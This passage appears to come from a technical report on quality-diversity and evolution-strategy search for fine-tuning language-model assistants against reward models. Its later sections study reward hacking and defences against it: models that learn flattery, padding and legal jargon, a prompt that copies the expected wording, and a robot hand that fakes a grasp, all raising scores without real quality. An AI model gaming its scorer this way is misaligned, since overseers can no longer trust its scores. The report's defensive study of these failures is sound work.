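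*Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cho and Han, 2026) restates a general result: if f always lies between −1 and 1, the curvature of f_σ is at most 2/σ² in any direction, however jagged f is. This makes pass-or-fail rewards usable, but the guarantee is weak. At σ = 0.001 the limit is 2 million, which would restrict the learning rate to 5 × 10⁻⁷, while the paper's experiments worked at 10⁻³. The result also doesn't rule out flat regions. At θ = −5σ, only about 3 samples in 10 million would pass the test, so a real search would sample only failures.

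The smoothing helps to move the mean of the distribution. The archive still stores individual samples, each with its own jagged score.

### Ties and small populations

Pass-or-fail scores often tie, and a tie gives the search no direction. Cho and Han changed a model's weights by σε and by −σε and compared how many problems the two copies solved. For a batch of B problems, the chance of a tie is roughly

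q ≈ 1 / √(4πB p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)),

where p is the model's accuracy and ρ measures how often the two copies get the same problems right. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 16 school mathematics problems, with p = 0.466 and ρ = 0.424, the formula gives 0.186. The measured rate was 0.19.

If one such pair ties with probability q, the chance that N pairs all tie is q^N, so two pairs bring it below 5% in this case. Across three model sizes and four batch sizes, getting below 5% took two to five pairs. Measuring q with 200 pairs and 16 problems takes 6,400 responses, so a developer can do it before a search.

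Training with two pairs still collapsed, and Cho and Han traced the failure to a common step that rescales the differences to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Rescaling two differences always gives +1 and −1 (or a fixed multiple), so a near tie moves the model as far as a clear win. Without the rescaling, two pairs were enough to improve the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models on school mathematics and question classification. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, avoided collapse on mathematics but did not improve.

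A reward model's scores are finer than pass or fail, so two solutions tie exactly only if all their text is the same. Near ties are a more likely problem. CMA-ES ranks solutions but ignores how far apart their scores are, so a small lead due to noise counts as much as a large one. A population of more than two or three solutions reduces the effect of any one lucky lead.

### Steps that stand out from the noise

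Larger parameter changes make real differences easier to see. Dailey and colleagues show that on a straight slope, an evolution strategy's expected progress, as a share of what it would make without noise, is

s / √(s² + n²),

where s is the typical difference in score that the slope produces across the samples and n is the size of the noise. If both are 0.5 points, the search makes 71% of the possible progress. With steps a tenth as long, s falls to 0.05 and the share falls to 10%. Very long steps bring in curvature, which hides the slope again, so the best step size lies in between.

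On Sudoku, steps of σ = 0.001 led to much better training than steps of 0.0001 or 0.00025. With the largest steps, all 30 altered copies scored worse than the model they came from for most of the run, yet the weighted average of their changes kept improving it. The copies' relative scores still showed which directions were better. Increasing the population improved each update only up to about 30 copies.

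MO-CMA-MAE stores only the sampled solutions and never evaluates the mean of its distribution, so a search like the Sudoku one would fill the archive with models worse than the one at the mean. Evaluating the mean once per generation and offering it to the archive adds about 3% more evaluations with 36 samples. The gap between the mean's score and the samples' average should be smaller with 30 parameters than in these experiments, which had from 60,000 to several billion, because each added direction of curvature lowers that average.

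### Where the noise comes from

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the variation that comes from sampling different answers to the same question from the variation that comes from choosing different questions. If P is the variance between responses to one prompt and D is the variance between prompts, a solution that gives K responses to each of N prompts has an average score with variance

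(D + P/K) / N.

Suppose D and P are both 2 and the developer can sample 200 responses. Using 200 prompts with one response each gives a standard error of 0.14, while using 100 prompts with two responses each gives 0.17. It is therefore better to add new prompts than to sample more responses per prompt, as long as the developer has more prompts.

Using the same prompts for every solution makes comparisons less noisy, because difficulty that affects two solutions equally cancels when their scores are subtracted. In Wang's example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 6 percentage points if their results are treated as unrelated. Comparing them problem by problem reduces it to 4, and also averaging over repeated answers reduces it to between 1 and 2. Across many tests, most of the noise remaining after pairing came from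 the sampled answers. Rerunning the same prompts cannot reveal the rest, so a search on one fixed set can favour solutions that happen to suit those prompts.

Some prompts are also more useful than others for telling candidates apart. *p1* (2026) compared candidate system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. The candidates' true rewards differed by more than the sampling noise on a test of following instructions, but by less on competition mathematics. When the researchers trained on single mathematics problems, training reward rose most on the problems where the candidates differed most. A developer could score 50 varied solutions on a large pool of prompts and keep the prompts that separate them, as long as the final check uses other prompts.

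The scorer can also add noise. A reward model normally gives the same text the same score, but a language-model judge that samples its verdict may not. If the errors are independent, averaging over prompts reduces them too. Changes that affect every verdict, such as a reworded instruction, are harder to average away. In *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026), rewording the instruction to a safety classifier shifted its score for the same input, with an average standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.30 depending on the model and the test. The judge and its instruction should therefore stay fixed throughout a search so that old and new scores are comparable. More evaluations won't remove a judge's consistent bias either, which *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) distinguishes from sampling noise.

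### How an archive turns noise into bias

Among many similar solutions, an archive keeps the one with the luckiest score, and the expected overestimate grows with the number of candidates. If 100 candidates are equally good, the highest score is expected to be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. Individual responses have a standard deviation of 2 points, as in the earlier example.

| Equally good candidates | Lead of the luckiest, in standard errors | In points, 100 prompts | In points, 10 prompts |
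|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 0.8 | 2.4 |

A solution kept for its lucky score then blocks better ones. If 100 candidates have a true quality of 5.0 and the archive keeps one that scored 5.5, a newcomer with a true quality of 5.3 has only a 16% chance of beating it on 100 prompts. The archive also tends to fill with assistants whose behaviour varies from response to response, because their scores are noisier. If one kind of assistant has twice the standard error of another, its luckiest member's score exceeds its true quality by twice as much.

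With several objectives, noise also creates false trade-offs. Among 100 solutions with identical true scores and independent errors on two objectives, about five will be non-dominated by chance. The cell then appears to contain five different compromises between helpfulness and harmlessness, although it contains only one.

In MO-CMA-MAE, every accepted score also raises the threshold front, and Zhao and Nikolaidis include no step that re-scores stored solutions. The front's lag gives some protection, because a good new solution can still enter while the front is below a score inflated by noise. That solution will look dominated by the one with the inflated score, so a developer who removes dominated solutions at the end should re-score the archive first.

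Errors in the measures put solutions in the wrong cells. Suppose an assistant's responses average 290 words, with a standard deviation of 150, and a cell boundary lies at 300. Over 100 prompts, the measured average has a standard error of 15 words, so the assistant lands in the longer cell 25% of the time. If that cell is empty, the archive records a new kind of behaviour that the assistant does not have.

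Noisy scores can greatly inflate an archive. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) used MAP-Elites to find behaviours for groups of robots. With one evaluation per candidate, the search produced 2,937 solutions, but only 823 remained in separate cells after each was re-evaluated 20 times, and 700 after 100 re-evaluations. With five evaluations per candidate, the search produced 1,957 solutions, of which 724 remained after 100 re-evaluations. The initial counts made the noisier search look far better, although it had found slightly fewer real behaviours.

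### Scores from different prompts

Bradley–Terry training leaves the scores for each prompt free to shift by a constant, and these offsets are large in practice. *Poolwise* (2026) estimates that differences between prompts account for between 34% and 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores on one dataset, but essentially none of the variance in human ratings of the same responses. On a second dataset, human ratings did vary between prompts, but less than the models' scores did.

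Part of an offset can come from irrelevant details. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) changed only the race or gender mentioned in a prompt and found that a reward model gave the same response a higher average score under the white or male version. A constant difference of this kind has no effect on GRPO, which compares responses only within a prompt, but it can affect an archive whose solutions answered different prompts.

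Here a new assistant is better than a stored one by half a point on every prompt.

| Solution | Quality relative to the offset | Average offset of its prompts | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored, first prompt set | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| New, second prompt set | 1.5 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| New, first prompt set | 1.5 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

On its own prompts the new assistant looks worse, and the archive rejects it. On shared prompts it wins by the full half point.

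Drawing fresh prompts for each generation, as reinforcement learning usually does, is therefore risky. Suppose half of the variance of 4 lies between prompts. The average offset of a ten-prompt batch then has a standard deviation of 0.45, so the largest offset among 100 batches would raise the score of every solution tested on that batch by about 1.1 points. Solutions from that generation could hold their cells for the rest of the search. With 100 prompts per batch, the increase would be about 0.35 points.

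The simplest remedy is to score every solution on the same prompts, which requires no extra responses but makes the search more likely to overfit to them. If the prompts must change, the developer can subtract the average score of some reference responses to each prompt, such as responses from the original model. One reference per prompt is not enough because, with the variances above, it would replace an offset with a variance of 2 with a random error that has the same variance and is also common to every solution. With twelve references, the number *Poolwise* used in one of its tests, the remaining error has a standard deviation 71% smaller than the original offset's. For 100 fresh prompts and 180 solutions per generation, twelve references per prompt would add 1,200 responses to the existing 18,000, or about 7%.

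Developers can also restrict the offsets while training the reward model. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) adds a small penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each training pair, which pulls their average towards zero. This makes scores from different reward models easier to combine, but the score levels will still be misleading for prompts whose training pairs were unusually good or bad.

### What the remedies cost

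Repeating every evaluation is the most obvious remedy for noise, but often a poor one. Halving the random error in each score takes four times as many responses, which would raise the cost of the 900,000-evaluation run from about $5,000 to $20,000. On a fixed budget, it means trying fewer solutions. Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, compared methods on a simulated arm and three simulated walking robots, and judged each archive by the median of 512 re-evaluations of every solution. MAP-Elites with a fixed number of repeats did no better than ordinary MAP-Elites on two of the robots, and worse when the budget was smallest. They suggest that the version with repeats rejects fragile early solutions that could have led to better ones.

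Re-scoring only the stored solutions uses the budget better, because most candidates never enter the archive. It also admits unusual solutions first and tests them later. One of Flageat and Cully's methods re-evaluates the whole archive in every generation and keeps a running average of each solution's scores. If noise raised a solution's first score by 0.5 points, that error still adds 0.25 points to the average after one re-evaluation and 0.125 after three. This method and a closely related one did best on their hardest robot task. But a full MO-CMA-MAE archive of 10,000 solutions would need 10,000 re-evaluations for every 180 new solutions, so the search would take more than 50 times as many evaluations.

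*Extract-QD Framework* avoids that problem by reserving a fixed 25% of each generation's evaluations for re-scoring. Its main method, Extract-ME, removes some stored solutions from the archive, re-evaluates them, and returns each to the cell that matches its averaged results. Each cell keeps up to eight candidates, so another can take over if the best one moves to another cell or turns out to be poor. The method re-scores leading candidates more often than the others.

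On the same four kinds of task, Extract-ME matched the best method on each and beat all the others on the hardest, while ordinary MAP-Elites was among the worst on all four. In a separate test on three robots, replacing 32 of 128 new solutions per generation with re-evaluations improved a method that uses policy gradients, without increasing the total budget. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies, though it comes from single-objective searches on robots.

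For the assistant, 25% would mean 135 new solutions and 45 re-evaluations per generation. Over 5,000 generations, each of 10,000 stored solutions would be re-evaluated 22 times on average. The emitters would have a quarter fewer samples for learning the covariance matrix, since the re-scored solutions didn't come from their current distributions. *Extract-QD Framework* suggests keeping several layers of Pareto fronts in each cell when there are several objectives. MO-CMA-MAE would need a further change because its threshold points aren't linked to solutions. When a lucky solution's score falls, the threshold it raised stays up unless the program records which solution produced each point or rebuilds the front from the corrected scores.

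Deep-Grid needs no re-evaluation. It keeps several solutions in each cell, for example 32, and lets any newcomer replace one of them, even if the newcomer scores lower. Solutions that scored well by luck are therefore soon replaced, while reliable ones survive through similar descendants. *Fast and stable MAP-Elites in noisy domains using deep grids* (2020) recommends this kind of approach when evaluations take a lot of computation, as they do with a language model. Deep-Grid did best on three of Flageat and Cully's four tasks. However, it has difficulty settling on the very best solutions, and in the later comparison it did poorly when errors in the measures were large relative to the cell size.

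Larger populations help CMA-ES because the weighted average cancels some of the noise in each update. They don't reduce the archive's bias toward candidates that scored high by luck, and the extra candidates create more chances for such scores.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) have already applied re-scoring to language models in *Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation*. They compare solutions by the median of three evaluations and re-score 10% of the archive in every generation. They report no experiments without re-scoring, so its contribution is unknown. They also report only 590 model calls for 500 evaluations, which looks too low. With 100 solutions stored, re-scoring alone would take at least ten calls for each new solution.

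### Are reward landscapes smooth enough to learn a covariance matrix?

A search benefits from a covariance matrix only if the score curves more in some directions than in others, at the scale of the search's samples, with differences larger than the noise. No published measurement shows whether reward model scores meet this condition. The general bound on the curvature of f_σ cannot establish it, because the bound also holds for a completely flat score.

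In their Sudoku measurements, Dailey and colleagues tested the same 300 random changes at several sizes. In most cases, the changes that did well at one size also tended to do well at another. This is encouraging because a search can use such a pattern to learn which way to move without learning any curvature.

*Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) gives some evidence that curvature differs between directions. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately with GRPO and with an evolution strategy, then moved the original weights along each method's total change. Accuracy rose and fell within a short distance along the GRPO direction but changed much more gradually along the evolution strategy's direction. A learned covariance would help most in a landscape with a few steep directions and many flat ones. They also found no drop in accuracy on the straight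 line between the two trained models, but they tested only three points between the ends, too few to reveal fine jitter. Guo and colleagues report that slopes varied only moderately across random changes to a prompt embedding. Neither result is a direct measurement of curvature.

All of these results concern test accuracy or parameter sets much larger than the 10 to 100 blending coefficients that suit CMA-ES. Before a search, a developer could start checking those coefficients directly by drawing 200 solutions at the intended σ, scoring each on two separate sets of 100 prompts, and correlating the two sets of averages. That takes 40,000 responses, or about $2 at the earlier prices for an 8-billion-parameter model. A correlation near zero would mean the ranking is mostly noise and the search needs a larger σ or more prompts.

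If the correlation is high, the second step is to look for curvature in the score. With 30 coefficients, a quadratic model of the score has 496 terms. Scoring 2,000 solutions on 100 prompts each to fit it would cost about $11. If the quadratic model predicts the scores of new solutions no better than a linear model, CMA-ES is also unlikely to learn a useful covariance matrix, because it needs about 2,000 evaluations to replace most of that matrix.

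## What happens when the search exploits errors in the reward models?

Repeated scoring reduces random noise, but it can't correct an error that a reward model makes every time. If a helpfulness model always gives flattering answers two extra points, a search for high scores will find settings that make the assistant flatter people. Scores and true quality usually rise together at first. Over-optimisation begins when the score keeps rising but quality stops improving or falls.

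### Measuring over-optimisation

Tracking how true quality changes during optimisation requires a great many human judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They optimised a language model against each smaller model and used the gold model to measure how quality changed.

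They optimised in two ways, with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. They measured how far each had moved from the original model by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This compares the probability of each new response with its probability under the original model, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in true quality followed

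best-of-n: d(α − βd),

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

Here α describes the early improvement and β the damage that builds up later. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-n performs best at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 responses, and the gain is gone by d = 5. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results with up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

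Larger reward models had a smaller β. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger language models gained less from the optimisation, but the gap between their reward scores and gold scores was about the same as for smaller ones.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the design with current models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the models trained on its labels had 0.6 to 4 billion. They asked how the highest attainable gain depends on the number of comparisons M. In their simplified model of the problem, no method can gain more than

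σ √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM))),

where σ is the spread of true quality, K is the allowed KL divergence and p is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. A small K leaves little room to improve, and a small M leaves too little information to choose well.

In the experiments, the peak gain grew roughly as √(log M), which rises by only 40% as the number of comparisons M goes from 600 to 300,000. The pattern also held when about a third of the labels were wrong. For the smallest reward models, however, growth proportional to log M fitted about equally well.

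The same divergence occurs with other kinds of scorer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes training on medical questions with answers scored against a rubric, a list of written criteria. The independent score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training score rose to 72%. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09 between steps 15 and 45, while its accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, 141 of 320 held-out answers had gone from right to wrong and four from wrong to right. The answers had also become 86 words longer on average, with more citations and legal jargon.

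When a search optimizes a flawed score, quality can rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that it can also improve throughout, fall from the start, or fall and then recover. Gradient-free search can exploit a scorer too. The paper cites a search over prompts in which one altered prompt raised a score for the quality of explanations from 23% to 80% by copying the expected wording, although the model got no better at identifying defects.

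None of these experiments searched over a few dozen blending coefficients. Best-of-n can exploit a different error on every prompt, while a blend of adapters has to produce a habit that raises scores across many prompts. That may limit the damage, but reward models are known to overvalue habits such as flattery and padding.

### Why rare, large errors matter

Suppose a response's score is U = V + X, where V is its true quality and X is the reward model's error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If we keep only responses that score at least 10, about half of each score comes from true quality on average, and the average true quality is about 5.1.

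Suppose that one response in a million gets an extra 10 points by mistake. Fewer than one ordinary response in a trillion scores 10 or more, so among responses scoring that high, the mis-scored ones outnumber the ordinary ones by about 650,000 to one. The average quality of the responses we keep falls to 0.56.

With a cut-off of 20, quality would recover, because a response would need real quality as well as the 10 extra points. But if the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of a large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, there are still larger errors to find at every cut-off. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that stricter selection then brings average quality back to where it started, provided that the error is independent of quality and quality has a much lighter tail. If independent errors have sufficiently light tails, quality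 keeps rising. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) also found that the tail determines whether too much optimisation is useless or harmful.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. One model's scores for 16,000 chatbot responses looked roughly normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores and found none that would yield high reward without a large KL divergence. These results are reassuring, but they cover only two models from 2024 or earlier, and the search could not be exhaustive.

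Light-tailed errors can still mislead the search if they depend on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the reward model makes errors only on mediocre responses, those with true quality V between −1 and 1, and these errors have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores still go to mediocre responses, because an error of 9 is far more likely than a true quality of 10. Kwa and colleagues think this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation* (2025) gives a case where large errors go with low quality and a lighter tail makes quality fall faster.

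In the assistant's archive, each objective is an average over prompts. One response that wrongly scores 1,000 raises a 100-prompt average by 10 points, enough to win a cell. Applying the logistic function to each score before averaging limits that response's contribution to 0.01. This transformation doesn't correct for a habit that slightly inflates the score on every prompt.

### How one faulty solution can empty a cell

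Suppose a cell holds three sound solutions with scores of (2, 8), (5, 5) and (8, 2), which together cover a hypervolume of 37. The search then finds a solution that the reward models score at (10, 10), although its true quality is (3, 3). This solution alone covers 100, so it adds 63, nine times as much as a sound solution at (6, 6) would add. It also dominates all three existing solutions, so the archive deletes them. In an archive with a single objective, the same error would delete only one solution.

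MO-CMA-MAE then rewards the search for finding more solutions with the same fault. Suppose its threshold front also contains the three sound points and its learning rate is 0.1. A second solution with the fault receives a reward of 56.7. The sound solution at (6, 6) receives only 0.7 after the first faulty solution enters and nothing after the second, so it can no longer enter the cell. Meanwhile, CMA-ES moves its mean towards the fault. If the fault also produces high scores in other styles, the search can spread it to neighbouring cells, where a solution scoring (10, 10) receives a reward of up to 100.

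The cell boundaries give some protection. If the fault only works in long answers, the archive keeps its sound short ones, whereas a search for one best assistant would return the faulty one. But each cell keeps its own highest scorer, so a faulty solution can displace a sound one in any of them. If one solution in 10,000 is faulty by chance, a run of 900,000 evaluations finds about 90 of them, enough to fill 9% of an archive with 1,000 cells. The search will probably find more than that, because it moves towards whatever scores well.

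Empty cells add to the problem because quality-diversity search is designed to fill them, which draws it towards unusual behaviour. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation pushes a model towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where superficial features dominate the score. For example, a reward model may have learned from answers of up to 400 words that longer is better. Scores in a cell for 1,500-word answers would then depend on that rule far outside the range where it held. Because the cell starts empty, a faulty solution can also enter it without having to beat a sound one.

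Before the search, a developer can find cells with almost no training examples by computing the measures for the responses in the reward models' training data. The developer could leave these cells out, or fill them only after people have compared some responses of that kind.

### Do several reward models help?

Adding objectives makes it harder for a solution with inflated scores to displace a whole Pareto front, but easier for one to enter it. A solution has to score well on every objective to dominate the whole front. Suppose each reward model inflates the scores of 1% of solutions, independently of the others. With three models, only one solution in a million gets three inflated scores. But about 3% get at least one, and a Pareto set keeps a solution if its one inflated score is the highest in the cell.

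An error in one reward model can be enough to delete sound solutions. An assistant that politely refuses everything may deserve a harmlessness score of 9. If the helpfulness model wrongly gives it 10, the assistant dominates all three sound solutions in the example and adds 53 to the hypervolume. The harmlessness score is correct, so it can't reveal the error in the helpfulness score.

To catch that error, the developer needs an ensemble, which is several reward models that score the same quality. Suppose three helpfulness models score a response at 10, 4 and 4. Using either the average, 6, or the lowest score, 4, would reduce the inflated score. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) supports averaging with a proof that relates the loss in true reward to the distance between the reward model and the true reward, and shows how an ensemble reduces it.

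Averaging cannot remove errors that the models share. If each of k models has an error variance of s², and any two models' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average has an error variance of

s² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

If the reward models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, four models are equivalent to only 1.6 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than two. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles often reduce over-optimisation, especially if their members differ before reward-model training. But it also reports that models built from related data and architectures can share the errors that a search finds.

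*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) tested an ensemble of four language models from different families, one of them the model in training. The reward was the average log-probability they gave to "Yes" when asked to evaluate a solution. It rose more smoothly than with a single evaluator, and accuracy on school mathematics improved at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising, so using different families was not enough to prevent exploitation.

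Shared errors also affect the measurements of over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues warn that their gold model may be correlated with the smaller models in a way that people's judgements are not. If the gold model overvalues some of the same features, the experiments underestimate the damage.

### POME: a quality-diversity search with a hidden oracle

Rimon and colleagues ran the closest test of an archive under these conditions. They searched for RNA, DNA and protein sequences using only predicted scores, and checked the results with an oracle, an evaluator hidden from the search.

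The RNA sequences had 50 letters and were meant to attract many ribosomes, the cell's protein-making machinery. The DNA sequences had ten letters and were meant to bind to a yeast protein. The third task was to make a fluorescent protein of 237 amino acids glow more brightly. For the first two tasks, the predictors learned only from the worse half of the known sequences, and for the third from a sample weighted towards dim proteins. The search therefore had to go beyond this data to find good sequences. The DNA oracle was a complete table of measurements, but the other two were neural networks trained on the full datasets, so they could be wrong too.

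Their method, POME, extends MAP-Elites with an ensemble of ten predictors. The average of the ten predictions, μ, estimates a sequence's score, and their standard deviation, σ, estimates the uncertainty. POME also uses a prior, the probability p(x) that a pretrained biological model gives to sequence x. This indicates how natural the sequence looks, but not how well it does the task. The same pretrained model also proposes the mutations. A sequence's final score is

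log p(x) + log P(y ≥ t),

where P(y ≥ t) is the estimated probability that its true score y reaches a threshold t. POME calculates this from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The threshold lies three quarters of the way from the lowest to the highest score in the available data.

Suppose the threshold is 0.75. A sequence with a prediction of 0.90 and an uncertainty of 0.30 has a 69% chance of reaching it. One with a prediction of 0.85 and an uncertainty of 0.05 has a 98% chance, so POME ranks it higher if both look equally natural. Below the threshold, greater uncertainty raises the chance. With a prediction of 0.60, the chance is 31% if the uncertainty is 0.30 and 0.1% if it is 0.05. POME can therefore still explore uncertain regions, and the prior steers it away from unnatural sequences there.

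POME-MO, the multi-objective version, treats predicted score and certainty (−σ²) as separate objectives. Each cell stores a Pareto set of up to ten sequences, ranging from more certain ones with modest predicted scores to uncertain ones with high predicted scores. The prior does not affect which sequences enter a cell. However, Rimon and colleagues used POME's combined score to pick the final 128 sequences, because picking by predicted score alone mostly returned very uncertain ones.

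The table gives the oracle's score for the best sequence and its average score for the final 128, on a scale where the best score in the full dataset is about 1. One-Shot QD is a version of MAP-Elites that subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. The prior-only version of POME does not use the predictors.

| Method | RNA: best, average | DNA: best, average | Protein: best, average |
|---|---|---|---|
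| MAP-Elites | 0.85, 0.77 | 0.78, 0.61 | 0.55, 0.43 |
| One-Shot QD | 0.86, 0.77 | 0.78, 0.61 | 0.70, 0.40 |
| CMA-ES | 0.99, 0.58 | 0.88, 0.60 | 0.50, 0.29 |
| POME | 1.03, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.61 | 0.96, 0.48 |
| POME-MO | 0.99, 0.77 | 0.80, 0.61 | 0.95, 0.49 |
| POME, prior only | 1.00, 0.82 | 0.86, 0.58 | 0.91, 0.47 |

POME's best sequences clearly beat those of MAP-Elites on all three tasks. The averages differ less, but the gap is larger across the full archives. On the RNA task, 85% of POME's cells held a sequence with a true score above 0.8, compared with 36% for POME-MO and 19% for MAP-Elites. On the protein task, the figures were 20%, 13% and 4%.

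The prior-only version, which used no predicted scores, found better top sequences on every task than MAP-Elites, which optimised the predictions without a prior. Predictions helped once the prior was in place. Treating every prediction as equally uncertain lowered the best protein score from 0.96 to 0.79, while replacing the pretrained model's mutations with random ones made little difference.

POME-MO fell between POME and MAP-Elites on the RNA task and roughly matched POME on proteins. It always keeps the sequence with the highest prediction in each cell, however uncertain that prediction is, and a Pareto set of reward scores has the same weakness. Making certainty an objective shows the developer which solutions are doubtful but doesn't remove them.

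CMA-ES used the same predictors but had no archive or prior. Its protein sequences differed from the nearest known sequence at an average of 183 of 237 positions, and they scored badly. The archive methods had to stay within ten changes of the natural protein, but MAP-Elites still over-optimised within that limit.

### What carries over to language models

The original language model could serve as the prior, since it gives a probability to any response. This would catch an assistant that earns high scores with gibberish or strange repetition, but not one that relies on flattery or padding, because fluent text can have a high probability and still be a poor answer. In the biological tasks, looking natural was a useful sign that a sequence would work, but text that exploits a reward model's errors often looks natural too.

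The prior also works against the archive's purpose, because an unusual style has a low probability under the original model and the prior would push solutions back towards ordinary styles. One remedy is to calculate the probability after instructing the original model to write in the style of the solution's cell. Longer responses also have lower total probabilities, so the developer should use the average per token.

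The ensemble can be applied more directly, but it is expensive. Each reward model costs $1,350 over a full run of 900,000 evaluations, so using ten models instead of one for each of the two objectives would raise the cost of scoring from $2,700 to $27,000. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes cheaper ensembles in which the models share most of their parameters. It cites a comparison in which giving each model its own LoRA adapter worked better against exploitation than giving each one only its own final layer.

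The developer can correct the reward models during the search because people can judge new responses the same day, whereas laboratory tests of new sequences can take weeks.

### Held-out evaluators and human checks

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can determine in advance where optimisation will start to do harm. The formula of Aouad and colleagues suggests that the allowed KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, but it doesn't give the limit for a new task, so it doesn't quite contradict this claim. The developer therefore has to watch during the search for the point where harm begins.

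A held-out evaluator is a reward model that the search never uses. If the search's own scores rise in a cell while the held-out score falls, the new solutions there are probably exploiting an error. If the developer saves the responses, scoring 10,000 stored solutions on 100 prompts each costs about $15 at the earlier price for a small reward model. The evaluator should be trained on different data and from a different base model, or it may share the error. The developer also shouldn't use it to select solutions, because repeatedly keeping the ones it scores highly would optimise against it too.

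By the time a check finds a fault, the archive may already have deleted the sound solutions. The developer should therefore keep a log of every solution the search evaluates. A log of 900,000 solutions with 30 parameters each takes up only about 108 MB. After removing a faulty solution, the program can rebuild the cell and its threshold front from the log.

People can catch errors that all the reward models share, but they can't check everything. Comparing the leading solution in each of 200 cells with the original model 20 times would take 4,000 comparisons, or about 67 hours at a minute each. Counting a solution as faulty if it loses at least 15 of its 20 comparisons would catch 80% of the solutions that people reject four times out of five, and wrongly flag 2% of those that are as good as the original. The best place to start is with solutions that added unusually large amounts of hypervolume,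 like the 63 in the example. People can also be wrong. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without actually grasping it.

The comparisons can also help retrain the reward models. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gain. In an archive, the new comparisons can come from the unusual cells where the reward models have the least data. After retraining, every stored solution needs new scores because the old ones came from a different model.

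### Limits on distance from the original model

Developers often penalise KL divergence during reinforcement learning to keep a model close to the original. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty had a similar effect to stopping training early. It did not improve true quality at a given KL divergence, although they caution that this result may depend on their settings. Kwa and colleagues proved that when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence by rarely producing an extremely overrated response, so limiting KL divergence can't prevent this.

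In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy fell from 50% to 33% while the recorded KL divergence was still below 0.01. Training software often records an average per token, so the divergence over whole responses may have been much larger, but the example shows that it is hard to choose a limit from the number alone. Limits also don't transfer between optimisers. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so CMA-ES would need its own limit, based on human checks at several distances.

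A fixed limit would also exclude some of the unusual styles the archive is meant to contain. The developer could instead make distance from the original model a measure, with separate cells for near, middling and far solutions. A distant solution with inflated scores of (10, 10) then couldn't delete sound solutions near the original model. Calculating the distance means running the original model over every response, which takes about as much compute as running one more reward model. Three distance bands would also triple the number of cells to fill.

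## How does it compare with other ways to get diverse behaviour from several rewards?

One search of arXiv in early December 2026 found no paper that runs MO-CMA-MAE on reward models. It returned only the paper by Zhao and Nikolaidis and two papers on the algorithm's predecessors, none of which uses reward models. A single search can miss papers, so someone may have tried it.

Such a run would combine covariance learning (through CMA-ES), hypervolume, an archive over measures, and objectives from reward models. The nearest existing methods have two or three of these. For example, ESSA uses CMA-ES with reward models but doesn't use hypervolume or an archive. The robot-policy study used only CMA-ES.

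The methods also differ in what they produce. MO-CMA-MAE would return many versions of an assistant to choose from. Some alternatives return one assistant that balances the rewards, and others return one whose answers to the same prompt vary. Varied answers are useful for brainstorming, but a hospital that wants every answer to be brief and formal needs a way to request that style.

### Merging separately trained models

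In 2023, Ramé and colleagues introduced rewarded soups, a method that trains one model for each reward and then averages the models' weights. Kong and colleagues use it as a baseline, with adapters on a shared frozen model. If a user cares 70% about helpfulness and 30% about safety, the blend is 70% of the helpfulness adapter and 30% of the safety adapter. Once the adapters exist, this takes no search.

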